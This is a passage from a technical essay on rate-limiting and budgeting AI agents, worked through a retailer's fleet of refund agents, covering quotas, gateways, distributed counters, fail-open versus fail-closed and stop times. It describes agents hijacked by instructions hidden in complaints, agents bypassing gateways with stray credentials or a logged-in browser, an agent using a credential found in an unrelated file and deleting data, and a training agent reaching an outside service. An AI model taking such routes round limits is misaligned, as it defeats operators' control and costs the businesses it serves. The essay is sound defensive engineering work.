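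Some honest applicants still need more than 50 certificates, such as a university with hundreds of departmental sites under one domain. They can ask for a higher limit, which takes a few weeks. Renewals made through a newer method are exempt from every limit, so an owner who has been adding new sites can still renew the certificates for existing ones.

Let's Encrypt allows each account five failed attempts per hour for each domain. If it counted failures against the domain alone, a stranger could block the owner by failing five times on purpose.

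The retailer's closest equivalent to a domain is a paid order. A fraudster can open 100 customer accounts for free, but has to pay for 100 orders to have 100 to refund. Counting refunds against the order as well as the customer makes extra accounts less useful.

### What the model providers count

Companies that sell access to AI models face the same choice, because a customer can create many keys. The main providers set their limits above the level of the key:

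- Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits for each organisation. A customer can set lower ones for its workspaces, which are subdivisions of its account.
- OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for the projects within them, but not for users.
- Google sets limits for each project, whatever number of keys the project has.

A developer with 50 keys in one project or workspace therefore has the same quota as a developer with one. Extra workspaces don't raise the quota at Anthropic either, because the organisation's limit applies even when the workspace limits add up to more. If an organisation has a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute and gives each of ten workspaces a limit of 30,000, the ten can still use only 40,000 between them.

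Google's limits are looser, since a second project has its own request limit. But *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced a monthly spending cap on the whole billing account, starting at $250 for paying customers. Extra projects may let a customer send requests faster, but they do not raise this cap.

A second organisation or billing account would bring a second quota, but providers make large quotas slow to get. New organisations at Anthropic may start below the standard limits and move up as they build a history, which the company describes as part of how it prevents fraud. Google reserves its top tier for accounts that have paid $1,000 and made their first payment at least 30 days ago. Getting ten accounts to that tier would take $10,000 in spending and at least 30 days.

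Limits on individual keys are still useful within the customer's total. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* mentions a monthly spending limit that customers can set for a key, which would contain the cost if someone stole the key.

None of this limits refunds, because the provider counts only the model's use and refunds go through the retailer's systems. The provider also has no separate quota for each person using the retailer's agents. OpenAI advises developers to set usage limits for their own users and to consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds them.

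### When an agent acts for a user

A refund agent's call involves at least two parties, the agent and the customer it is helping. How the agent logs in determines which party's quota the limiter can charge the call to.

An agent can act on the user's behalf. The user logs in and receives an access token, a short-lived credential unrelated to the tokens in a bucket. The agent exchanges it for a narrower credential that works only for the service it needs to call. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) explains that the new credential identifies both the user and the agent. According to AWS, the gateway then applies the user's limits to the agent's calls as if the user had made them.

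Alternatively, the agent can log in with its own machine credential. Its calls then carry only the agent's identity, so per-user limits do not apply to them. AWS advises operators to add a limit on the agent itself, based on the credential field that identifies the agent.

An operator who forgets this step may end up with no limit at the gateway. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* warns that when the gateway cannot find the value a limit counts by, it lets the request through. If every limit counts by the user's role and the agent's credential contains no role, only the service's own ceiling restricts how often the agent can call.

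Having the retailer's agents act on the customer's behalf has a clear advantage, because the refund service can then identify the customer. Suppose each customer may have two refunds a month without review. The service can reject the third request whichever of the 200 agents receives it, whereas if it could identify only the agent, a customer refused by one agent could try another. The customer's quota also limits an attacker who hides instructions in a complaint, as long as the agent's credential works only for that customer's orders.

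Machine credentials suit work done with no user present, such as a nightly job that refunds cancelled orders. They also keep the agent's use separate from the user's. Otherwise, an agent stuck in a loop might use up the quota an employee needs for the rest of the day.

A credential that names both the customer and the agent lets the retailer count each refund against both quotas, but the retailer has to set a separate limit for each. If it instead sets one limit per combination of customer and agent, a customer allowed two refunds can get two from each of the 200 agents, or 400 in all. When every refund must pass both the customer's limit and the agent's limit, the customer can get at most two refunds in total.

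### Sub-agents

If each new agent gets its own full quota, an agent that can start others can multiply its quota, even if nobody intends to evade the limit. For example, if each agent starts three more and this continues for four generations, there will be 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents with 121 quotas.

The remedy is to make a child spend from its parent's allowance. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, call this a conservation law. If a parent has a budget B and gives its children budgets b₁ to bₖ, then

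b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B.

The same rule applies when child agents create their own children, so the first agent and all its descendants together stay within its budget, however many there are. A parent can divide its budget equally or by the expected difficulty of each task. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% for unexpected costs and returning whatever a child does not use to a common pool.

Their budgets are fixed totals. With token buckets, the children's refill rates must add up to no more than the parent's, and so must their burst sizes. The parent must also take a child's starting tokens from its own bucket. Otherwise it could give a child tokens for ten refunds, shut it down once it had issued them, and start another with ten more. Letting all the children draw directly on the parent's bucket is simpler and avoids leaving tokens idle with a child that doesn't need them, but one child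 can then use up everything.

Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. In each trial, a coordinating program divided a budget of model tokens among three agents, which gathered material, analysed it and wrote a report. The three budgets never added up to more than the total, but the software checked the sum before the agents started, so this mainly confirms that the check worked. Keeping an agent within its budget was harder. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the system stopped it, because the system can count the tokens used in a model call only after the call ends. A refund limiter does not have this problem, since it can check the amount before paying.

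In a separate experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a budget, the pair used an average of 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606, a 90% reduction, and solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The budget was 50,000 tokens, far above what the pair normally used, so they can rarely have reached it. The pair with a budget was also told how much it had left and was allowed at most three rounds of revision instead of six, which probably explains most of the saving.

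### Two hundred agents with one fault

Conservation applies to a fleet as well as to a family of agents. If each of the 200 refund agents has the earlier bucket (r = 10 an hour, b = 20), one flaw that makes them all fail at the same time can result in 200 × 27 = 5,400 refunds in 45 minutes, or $270,000.

Suppose the retailer adds one bucket for the whole fleet, with r = 200 an hour and b = 100, and requires every refund to pass both. The fleet can then issue at most 100 + 200 × 0.75 = 250 refunds, or $12,500, in 45 minutes. The table gives the worst case over 45 minutes for each arrangement.

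| Buckets | One faulty agent | All 200 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| One for each agent | 27 refunds, $1,350 | 5,400 refunds, $270,000 |
| One for the fleet | 250 refunds, $12,500 | 250 refunds, $12,500 |
| Both | 27 refunds, $1,350 | 250 refunds, $12,500 |

The fleet's limit can be far below the sum of the agents' limits because honest agents are seldom all busy at once. Suppose each of the 200 agents averages one refund every two hours, around the clock, and customers complain independently of one another. The fleet then averages 100 refunds an hour and rarely exceeds 130. But about once a day, one of the agents will issue five or more in an hour, at least ten times its average. An agent's own bucket therefore needs much more slack, relative to its average, than the fleet's does.

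A busier fleet needs a higher limit. If every agent issued five refunds an hour, the fleet's bucket would have to refill at 1,000 an hour or more. At that minimum rate, with the same burst of 100, the worst case would be 850 refunds, or $42,500. That is still less than a sixth of the loss without a fleet limit.

The fleet bucket can also block legitimate refunds. Twenty hijacked agents that each issue ten refunds an hour use up its entire refill, and the other 180 then have to refuse customers who are owed money. A courier strike would have a similar effect even with no faulty agents, because thousands of customers would complain in the same week. The limiter can't distinguish that surge from 200 faulty agents, so someone has to be able to check and raise the limit.

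AWS recommends the same two layers for people who share a role. In its example, all users with the "Basic" role share 100 requests a minute, and each of them can make at most 20. Without the individual limit, one user could use all 100. Microsoft offers an overall limit on the AI gateway of Azure Databricks, a data platform, which applies to all traffic regardless of the user.

People outside a group can also use up its quota if the limiter does not check permissions first. AWS's gateway applies rate limits before access rules, so a request it later refuses still counts against the shared quota. AWS advises giving users without access a rate of zero, which blocks their requests before they use any of the quota.

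### Signatures that name the platform

The retailer issues credentials to its own agents, but an online shop has no such control over the agents that visit it. It can see an address and the name the visiting program gives itself, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that gives visiting agents an identity a site can check. It comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

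Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the group's draft, set out how it works:

1. The agent's platform publishes its public keys at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with a matching private key and includes the web address in the request.
3. The site fetches the keys from that address, keeps a copy, and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed certain parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the purchase. But it gives the site an identifier to count requests against, which stays the same when the platform changes servers and which other programs cannot use without the private key.

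The signature may cover only the name of the site and the address of the agent's keys. Meunier and Major point out that such a signature is valid for any request to that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. Someone who obtained a signed request to view a product could use its signature to place orders until it expired, and the site would count those orders against the platform. For purchases, a site should require a signature that covers the type of request, the exact page and the contents.

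The draft also does not make identities costly. A platform can abandon one web address and set up another, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that nothing prevents this, because the protocol is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their agents. The owner of one domain can also publish separate keys under any number of subdomains. A site could instead count by registered domain, as Let's Encrypt does. Each extra quota would then cost the price of a domain, though an operator could still pay for many.

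The larger limitation is that the signature identifies the platform, not the person using it. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, excludes authenticating an agent's end user. Cloudflare also opposes using the signatures to identify individuals because it considers the privacy risk unacceptable. Lee's *The age of agents* describes Cloudflare's category of "signed agents", whose first members included ChatGPT agent and the remote-browser company Browserbase. Users direct these agents, but the platform signs the requests, so a site that limits by signature applies one limit to all of a platform's users.

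When a platform's users all share one quota, one user's abuse punishes everyone. Suppose a shop allows a platform 600 checkouts an hour, and the platform's honest users need 300. One abusive user then adds 5,700 attempts. If the shop refuses requests at random, only one in ten of the 6,000 gets through, and honest users complete 30 checkouts an hour instead of 300. Raising the limit to 6,000 would let all the honest users through, along with all 5,700 of the abuser's attempts.

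A shared limit gives the platform a reason to stop abuse, and the platform is in the best position to do so because it knows which user sent each request. It can set a quota for each user and suspend the abuser. The shop cannot see the users, so it has to trust the platform to do this. It can threaten to block the platform, but the threat is not very credible if the platform is large. For example, a shop with typical traffic that blocked Meta's Muse would turn away more than half of its agent-assisted customers. Honest users can do little about the abuse except change platforms.

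## Choosing where to enforce the limit and how to keep the count

Where a limiter runs determines what it can count and who can switch it off. A shop can count checkouts only by platform, while the platform can count them by user, because each sees a different part of the request. Who can switch the limiter off matters when the operator is the one doing harm.

### Four places for a limiter

The retailer can limit refunds inside each agent's program, at a gateway between the agents and their tools, at the edge of the payment service, or through the model provider.

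| Place | Who controls it | What it can see | Faulty agent | Hijacked agent | Malicious operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The operator's developers | Everything this agent does, but no other agent | Covered | Covered only while the attacker can't reach the counter | Not covered |
| Gateway | The operator | The contents of every call its agents send through it | Covered | Covered if there is no way round | Not covered |
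| Edge of the service | The service | Every request to the service, but often not which agent sent it | Covered | Covered | Covered if identities are hard to multiply |
| Model provider | The provider | What the model reads and writes, but not what happens next | Partly | Partly | Until the operator changes models |

A limiter inside the agent's program is the easiest to add because it needs no extra server. It works well against a simple fault, such as an agent stuck in a loop. It is weaker against hijacking, especially if the agent can run code or edit files on the same machine, because the attacker can then change the counter through the agent. Each program also counts only its own refunds, so the retailer would have 200 separate counts but no total.

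A gateway puts the counter on a separate server that all 200 agents share. AWS favors this arrangement, arguing that an agent cannot see the rules there or reason its way around them, whatever an attacker tells it. The gateway also saves each team from writing its own counter.

A limit in either place can't restrain a malicious operator, who runs both the program and the gateway, so someone else has to enforce one. If the operator is an outsider whose agents pose as customers, the retailer should enforce limits per order and per customer in its own refund service, since that is the service the agents act on. If the retailer's own agents are the problem, the payment company is the last party that can stop them. It can see the amount, the card and the original payment, but it usually sees the retailer as one client and can't tell the 200 agents apart.

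The model provider can see that the model wrote a refund call but not whether the retailer's software carried it out. A short program written by the model can also issue a thousand refunds without another request to the provider. The provider can stop a malicious operator's agents on every service at once by suspending the operator's account. But the operator can move to another provider or run a downloadable model on its own machines.

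Limits in several places can back each other up. The retailer could keep the fleet's bucket at the gateway and also ask the payment company to enforce a daily cap, set higher than the gateway's limit, which would still apply if the gateway failed.

### Closing the ways round

The bound b + rT covers only actions that go through the limiter. For example, AWS's gateway can apply its rules to an agent's tool calls, model calls and messages to other agents, but AWS notes that it can do this only when the agent sends them through the gateway.

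An agent that holds a credential for the service can call it directly, as the PocketOS agent did after finding one in an unrelated file. Agents can also accumulate credentials through normal work. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes an agent that receives an email credential for one task and still has it during the next, which doesn't involve email. Anyone who hijacks the agent during the second task can send email.

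Even without stray credentials, an agent can bypass the limit through a second network path. Suppose a refund agent also controls a web browser that is logged in to the payment company's website. The agent can click the refund button there without triggering the gateway's limit on the refund tool.

Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* advises operators to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to rely on controls outside it, including credential isolation and egress filtering. For the retailer, credential isolation means only the gateway holds the payment key, and egress filtering means the network blocks every outgoing connection from the agents' machines except those to the gateway. The retailer needs both. Without credential isolation, an agent that found the key could email it to an attacker, who could use it from elsewhere. An agent could also use any other credential it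 came across if the network didn't block its connections. A stolen copy of the payment key is useless on its own if the payment company also rejects the key from any address but the gateway's.

### AWS's AgentCore gateway

Each rate limit in AgentCore, AWS's gateway for agents, specifies what to count by, such as the user, the tool or both, and the rate allowed for each value. AWS allows up to 50 limits per gateway, and a request must pass all of them. According to AWS, the gateway checks the most specific limits first and stops at the first refusal. An agent that keeps retrying after exhausting its own limit should therefore not use up the limit shared by the fleet. The gateway checks rate limits before access policy.

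Changes to the limit take effect within 30 seconds, and the old limit applies until then. If the retailer noticed a fault and set the refund limit to zero, a fleet with a full bucket (b = 100, r = 200 an hour) could still issue 101 refunds, worth $5,050, in those 30 seconds.

AWS lets the retailer set a rate but not the burst size b, so the retailer has to measure b. In *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, Kamino (2026) set a limit of two calls a minute, sent calls in quick succession after a quiet period, and found that fourteen passed. If each call had issued a $50 refund, the retailer would have paid out $700 at once, not the $100 a minute implied by the limit. This was one informal test and AWS may change the burst size, but it shows why an operator should test a limit after the agents have been idle.

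### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April, Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that checks an agent's actions against an operator's rules. It runs inside the agent's program and, according to Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, evaluates the rules before every tool call. Microsoft says this adds less than 0.1 milliseconds of delay for a single agent in a single program.

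Microsoft's *Rate Limiting* describes two kinds of limit in the toolkit. One is a token bucket whose size and refill rate the developer chooses. The other, `max_tool_calls`, is a maximum number of tool calls for the agent's whole task. The toolkit doesn't enforce this maximum, so setting it to 3 has no effect unless the developer also writes code that reads the number, counts the calls and stops the agent.

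In Microsoft's example, the bucket is in the program's memory and starts full, so an agent that crashes and restarts would get a new burst unless the developer stores the bucket's level somewhere that survives the crash. With b = 20, ten restarts would allow 200 more refunds.

The security site Runtime Guard points to a note in Microsoft's documentation that the rules and the agent run in the same process and trust boundary. An attacker who controls that process can reach the limiter. Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine. This protects agents from one another, but each limiter still shares a container with its agent. The toolkit is therefore good for stopping loops early, but a cap that must withstand hijacking needs a counter outside the agent's container.

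### Separate counters and late counters

A gateway or edge often runs in many data centres, which have to agree on how many actions an identity has taken. If k locations each apply the full limit and never compare counts, the bound becomes

n ≤ k(b + rT).

Suppose the retailer runs a gateway in each of three regions and gives each gateway the fleet's full bucket. In 45 minutes, the agents can issue 3 × 250 = 750 refunds, or $37,500, instead of $12,500.

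The retailer could give each region a third of the limit instead. That brings the total back to the intended limit but wastes allowance whenever demand is uneven. If all of the fleet's usual 100 refunds an hour came through the European gateway during the European day, that gateway's refill of 67 an hour would cover only two thirds of them, while the other regions' allowances went unused.

A shared counter avoids this, but updates take time to arrive. A limiter that sees the count as it was several seconds ago keeps allowing requests for that long after the agents reach the limit. The excess is

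overshoot = arrival rate × lag.

If 200 hijacked agents each request one refund per second and the count lags by five seconds, 1,000 extra refunds go through. They total $50,000, four times what the fleet's limit allows in 45 minutes.

The limiter should record the excess as a debt, as a loose bucket does. If the fleet exceeds its limit by about 1,000 refunds and the bucket refills at 200 an hour, the fleet then has to wait about five hours for its next refund. A limiter that only sets the level to zero would allow another 1,000 or so as soon as a new token arrived, 18 seconds later.

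Exact limits on each agent also reduce the overshoot. If each agent can issue only three refunds at once and one more per minute, the 200 agents together can issue at most 600 refunds during the lag, whether it lasts five seconds or thirty.

### How Cloudflare and AWS count now

Cloudflare's data centres still share counters only if they are in the same geographical location, according to its *Request rate calculation*. Desgats explained in 2017 that a central counter would be too slow to reach and hard to keep available, and that Cloudflare's network normally sends all traffic from one address to the same nearby data centre anyway.

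That reasoning works for addresses but not for keys or accounts, which agents can use in many places at once. If a key has a limit of 50 requests a minute and its holder runs agents near each of 20 Cloudflare locations, the agents can make a total of 1,000 requests a minute.

Counts within a location also lag behind the requests. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting rules* says the delay can be up to a few seconds and cautions that the rules are not meant to let through a precise number of requests. Cloudflare has another limiter for programs that customers run on its servers. It also applies that limiter's threshold per location, and describes the limiter as permissive and unsuitable for accurate accounting. In a test in Classmethod's *I researched how to introduce rate limiting to a site*, a limiter set to 10 requests a minute refused only a few out of 100.

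AWS attaches each AgentCore rate limit to one gateway, so a retailer with gateways in three regions would probably have three separate counts. AWS's web firewall, a separate product that protects sites and services, can count traffic to several sites together if they share a rule. But AWS says the firewall checks that count only about every 10 seconds. AWS's *Rate-based rule caveats* puts the usual delay in enforcing the limit below 30 seconds, although it can reach several minutes. At 200 refunds a second, a 30-second delay would let through 6,000 extra refunds, or $300,000 at $50 each.

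To allow for the delay, AWS suggests setting the threshold below the intended limit, for example at 150 if the operator wants to stop requests at 200. That margin of 50 covers a 10-second delay only if no more than five requests arrive each second. Changing the threshold during an attack is risky because it resets the firewall's counts and can suspend limiting for up to a minute.

Vercel's *WAF Rate Limiting* describes separate counters for each region. *Rate Limiting*, the documentation for the web firewall Bunny Shield, describes counts that cover its whole network but typically take up to a few seconds to update. All of these designs are reasonable for protecting web servers, but a retailer should not use any of them as its only cap on refunds.

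### Sharing one limit between many limiters

In *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (2007), Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues tried to make many limiters behave like a single token bucket. Their example was a company with 10 hosting centres that wants to limit one customer to a total of 100 megabits a second across all of them.

In their design, each limiter measures its own traffic many times a second and sends the result to a few others chosen at random, which pass the information on. The researchers compared three ways of using these reports:

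- **Global token bucket.** Each limiter's bucket refills at the full global rate and loses tokens for both local traffic and the traffic reported elsewhere.
- **Global random drop.** Each limiter estimates total demand and discards packets with probability (demand − limit)/demand. If demand is 15 Mbps and the limit is 10, it discards a third.
- **Flow proportional share.** Each limiter has its own token bucket and gets a share of the global rate according to how many connections are competing for capacity there.

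In a test with two limiters sharing a 10 Mbps limit, three connections went through one and seven through the other. All three methods kept the total near 10 Mbps over one-second periods, but the global token bucket gave almost everything to the limiter with seven connections. The global token bucket also depended heavily on fresh reports, so the researchers abandoned it.

Of the two remaining methods, proportional share scaled better. It held a limit of 50 Mbps with 490 limiters, using 23 Kbps per limiter for the reports, whereas random drop failed to hold that limit with more than 50 limiters. Proportional share needs less frequent updates because the number of connections changes more slowly than the number of packets. In a trial on 10 real sites across North America with a total limit of 5 Mbps, demand shifted to four sites. Fixed shares would have limited those four to a combined 2 Mbps,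 but proportional share let them use the full 5 Mbps, with occasional bursts above it.

In *Distributed Rate Limiter*, a later replication by Stanford students Torre, Chang and Wang, traffic under random drop peaked near 20 Mbps against a limit of 10 Mbps because lag made the limiters start discarding packets too late. The students had to make the limiters discard more aggressively and start at 90% of the limit when traffic was rising, and the total still settled at about 10.4 Mbps. With proportional share, traffic stayed close to the limit after a short start-up period.

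These methods work less well for refunds than for network traffic. Proportional share relies on ordinary internet connections slowing down when packets are lost, but a hijacked agent need not slow down when the limiter refuses a refund. Raghavan and colleagues left hostile conditions to future work. Exceeding the limit is also more harmful with refunds, because the retailer may never recover the money, while a brief burst above 5 Mbps does no lasting harm.

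A fleet that issues only 100 refunds an hour can use a simpler solution, one that Cloudflare could not use for every web request. All three gateways can request tokens from one central database, which checks the level and deducts the token in a single uninterrupted step. A request to another continent might take a fraction of a second, which a customer waiting for a refund won't notice.

If that delay is too long, each gateway can take tokens from the central bucket in advance, say 10 at a time. In any period T, the three gateways can then use the tokens they already held plus those they take during the period, so the bound becomes b + rT + 3 × 10. This raises the maximum in 45 minutes from 250 refunds to 280. Both designs depend on the central database, so the retailer has to decide what happens when it stops working.

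### Failing open or failing closed

When a limiter can't check the count, it can either let requests through (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed). AWS's gateway fails open by default, and AWS warns customers not to "rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary".

A configuration mistake can let a caller bypass a limit, just as an outage can. If an AgentCore limit lists callers by name, it doesn't apply to any caller missing from the list. A retailer that forgot to list its 200th agent would have no limit of its own on that agent. AWS recommends adding a catch-all entry for callers not named.

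The reason to fail open is availability, since a limiter that fails closed can bring down a working service when it breaks. Failing closed would be the worse choice for order lookups, because ten minutes of unlimited lookups might slow the retailer's database, but ten minutes without any would leave all 200 agents unable to help customers.

Failing closed is the better choice for refunds. At 100 refunds an hour, a ten-minute outage makes about 17 customers wait. If the limiter instead fails open for those ten minutes while all 200 agents are hijacked and each requests one refund a second, 120,000 refunds go through, worth $6 million. A hijacking and an outage would rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker might cause the outage by flooding the limiter with requests. If the limiter fails closed, the attacker could use the same flood to block legitimate refunds, but the retailer can queue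 those and pay them later.

Refusing an action can also do harm, and then failing closed is wrong even for a consequential action. If an agent's job is to freeze stolen cards, each refused freeze gives a thief more time. The retailer should therefore decide whether to fail open or closed for each type of action, by comparing the harm from a refusal with the harm from an unlimited burst.

An intermediate option is to fall back on local counts when shared ones are unavailable, as the API-management company Unkey designed its limiter to do. Raghavan and colleagues proposed a stricter version, in which each of N limiters lowers the global limit by 1/N of its original value for every peer it loses contact with. If there were three gateways, one cut off from the other two would enforce a third of the limit. For refunds, the fallback buckets should also start empty, because full ones would allow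 the agents a second burst.

Microsoft's toolkit blocks an action if an error occurs while it is checking a rule. But if the developer forgets to load any rules, the toolkit allows every action by default, and the dashboard still labels the agent "governed". Strict mode avoids this by refusing every action that no rule explicitly permits.

AWS's gateway has a similar split between its two kinds of limit. Its temporal policies, which are rules over a session's history, block any action that no rule permits, and AWS also rejects requests without a session identifier. But the policies' counts last only one session, and editing the policies ends all open sessions. The gateway's rate limits persist across sessions but fail open.

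The retailer can get a limit that both persists and fails closed by building it into its refund service. The service would deduct the token and record the refund for payment in the same database transaction, which completes both steps or neither. If the database is down, the service can't approve refunds.

### Three tests

The retailer can check these choices with test refunds before the agents handle real money. It should count the refunds that went through in the payment company's test system, because Microsoft's toolkit logs what an agent attempted and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded. A gateway's log also omits any call that bypasses the gateway.

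**A burst from several regions.** With the fleet's bucket full, the retailer sends 150 refund requests from each of three regions within a few seconds. It spreads the 450 requests over all 200 agents so that no agent reaches its own limit. The expected count depends on how the gateways share the limit:

| Arrangement | Refunds that pass |
|---|---|
| One exact counter | 100 |
| A third of the limit in each region | 99 |
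| A full, separate limit in each region | 300 |
| One counter that lags | Between 100 and 450 |

To test a limiter outage, the retailer empties the refund bucket and cuts the gateways off from the counter for nine minutes. During the outage, it sends 20 refund requests and 20 order lookups. If refunds fail closed and lookups fail open, no refund requests and all 20 lookups should pass. The retailer then reconnects the counter and immediately sends 100 refund requests. The bucket refills at 200 tokens an hour, so it should have gained 30 tokens in nine minutes, and 30 requests should pass. If all 100 pass, reconnecting the counter has refilled the bucket.

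To check whether an agent can bypass the gateway, a tester tries to reach the payment company directly from the agent's machine, first with every credential the agent can find and then through the agent's browser. No attempt should succeed by either route. The tester also tries to issue store credit and gift cards through the gateway while the refund bucket is empty, and these attempts should all fail too.

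## Setting the rate, the burst and the response to a refusal

A limiter that passes those tests still needs a suitable capacity and refill rate. The refund agent's bucket, which holds 20 tokens and gains 10 an hour, has only been an example so far. The right figures depend on how much the retailer can afford to lose, how quickly it can stop an agent, and how many refunds it owes its customers.

### From a bearable loss to r and b

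Suppose each action does at most h of harm, and the retailer needs time D to notice that an agent has gone wrong and stop it. The bucket lets through at most b + rD actions in that time, so

loss ≤ h(b + rD).

If L is the largest loss the retailer can bear from one agent, r and b have to satisfy

b + rD ≤ L/h.

Take a busy agent that issues five refunds an hour on average, day and night. Suppose the retailer can bear a loss of $750, no refund exceeds $50, and stopping the agent takes 45 minutes, as long as the error at Knight Capital lasted. Then b + 0.75r can be at most 15. The earlier bucket fails, because it allows 27 refunds in 45 minutes. These five all pass:

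| Refill per hour (r) | Bucket size (b) | Worst case in 45 minutes | Honest refunds refused, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | $700 | 63 |
| 8 | 9 | $750 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7 | $700 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 6 | $750 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 3 | $750 | 64 |

The last column comes from queueing theory. The missing tokens behave like a queue that holds up to b entries and processes r an hour, and the limiter refuses a refund when the queue is full. The calculation assumes that customers complain independently of one another and that nobody retries.

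At the two extremes, the limiter refuses about 40 times as many honest refunds as it does at the best setting, and the worst case is roughly the same. A refill of 6 an hour is barely above the average demand of 5, so the bucket takes hours to recover from a busy spell. A bucket of 3 recovers quickly, but the limiter refuses a fourth customer who arrives within a few minutes.

The middle three buckets perform similarly on an ordinary day. If complaints are independent, the retailer gets no more than 11 refund requests in 99% of hours and no more than 13 in 99.9%, and each of these buckets can allow at least 17 in an hour if it starts full. But real complaints come in clusters. If a courier loses a van and requests double to ten an hour for the day, the bucket that gains 8 an hour must refuse at least a fifth of them. The bucket that gains 10 refuses about 7%, and the one that gains 12 refuses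 about 3%. The retailer should therefore choose r = 12 and b = 6.

Before relying on that choice, it should replay a few months of real refunds through the bucket and count the refusals, because its customers' requests won't follow the formula exactly. It also needs a stricter percentile than the 99th. If each agent exceeded its limit in 1% of hours, a fleet of 200 would run into refusals 48 times a day. The same fleet would attempt 24,000 refunds on an ordinary day, and with r = 12 and b = 6 the limiters would refuse about four of them.

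These figures cover the case where one agent goes wrong. The same calculation gives the size of the bucket that all 200 agents share if it uses the average and the bearable loss for the whole fleet.

### How long it takes to stop an agent

The refill rate has to exceed the average honest demand, which sets a limit on D. If honest customers need a refunds an hour, then

D < (L/h − b)/a.

With L = $750, b = 6 and five refunds an hour, D must be less than 1.8 hours. A retailer that needs longer can't keep the loss to $750 with this bucket unless it refuses refunds it owes. If nobody checks the agents for 14 hours overnight, even a refill of five an hour, with nothing to spare, allows 76 refunds, or $3,800.

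D has three parts: the time until something raises an alarm, the time until someone decides to act, and the time until the stop takes effect. These can differ greatly in length, as they did in an incident at OpenAI on September 20, 2026. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after an agent in training first reached an outside service, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

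That totals about 2.7 hours, during which a hijacked refund agent with the new bucket could issue 38 refunds, or $1,900. If the stop had worked as soon as someone acknowledged the alert, the agent could have issued 9, or $450. Most of the difference comes from the one step that OpenAI expected to be automatic.

OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central stop system for the company's research jobs that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. Monitoring software sends the central system the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because this software caches recent permissions for a short time instead of looking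 each one up. If the central system breaks down or someone tampers with it, every request fails.

A refund agent that gains 12 tokens an hour gains enough for only about a tenth of a refund in 35 seconds, so a faster stop would save almost nothing. It matters far more that the stop works every time, and the retailer should rehearse it. The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, detection and acknowledgement alone took 15 minutes.

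Stopping the model's output may also fail to stop its actions, because a script it has already started can keep running. The retailer can block further refunds by setting the agent's refund limit to zero at the refund service. No stop is quick enough for a single destructive action, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, so the formula helps only with harm that accumulates.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

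Many owners discover a runaway agent only when they see the bill. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents spent more on model use than their owners intended. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Those 110 include the 63 confirmed cases, and the other 47 mostly describe missing budget controls without a specific overrun. A second reader classified the reports independently and agreed with Khan on 89% of the labels.

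The largest loss a single user reported was about $2,150. One user of Anthropic's coding agent lost $235 over four days, a very long D for a program that makes a call every few seconds. Developers often fixed the underlying bugs quickly, sometimes on the day of the report, but Khan found no case in which the fix came before a user had paid. Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports, although the two readers agreed only moderately on causes. Because Khan searched specifically for failures, the catalogue doesn't show how common they are.

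Khan also tested existing caps by setting a budget of two cents and giving an agent a task that sends it into a retry loop. Three popular frameworks limited the number of steps or turns, and two other tools tracked the cost but checked it only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 of their runs. Khan's own limiter reserved the highest possible cost before each call, refused the call if the budget could not cover it, and never overspent.

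The 30 runs were nearly identical because Khan turned off the model's randomness, so they amount to little more than one run each. But another 160 runs of Khan's limiter with varying randomness also stayed within budget. The programming language made no difference to the outcome for a single agent, since a four-line counter that also checked beforehand did equally well.

Checking beforehand can still fail if several agents share a budget. In another of Khan's tests, three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each made a call that used 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its use, so together they used 69. This happened in all 30 runs. When the program let only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve units, they no longer exceeded the budget.

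Reserving the highest possible cost can make a limiter refuse calls that the budget would have covered. Khan's default estimates were four to six times the actual cost, because nobody knows in advance how much a model will write. In a live trial with a five-cent budget, the limiter served 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a fifth of the money unspent, presumably because the remainder could not cover another worst-case call.

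### A budget set from honest use

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested budgets derived from normal use against attacks that try to make an agent waste model tokens. Their method of setting budgets would also work for refunds.

Their system divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step a budget:

1. It runs honest training tasks and records the most that any step in each task needed.
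2. It takes the 95th percentile of those figures.
3. It adjusts the result using training tasks left out of that calculation, so that a budget fitted to one set of tasks is less likely to be too tight for another.
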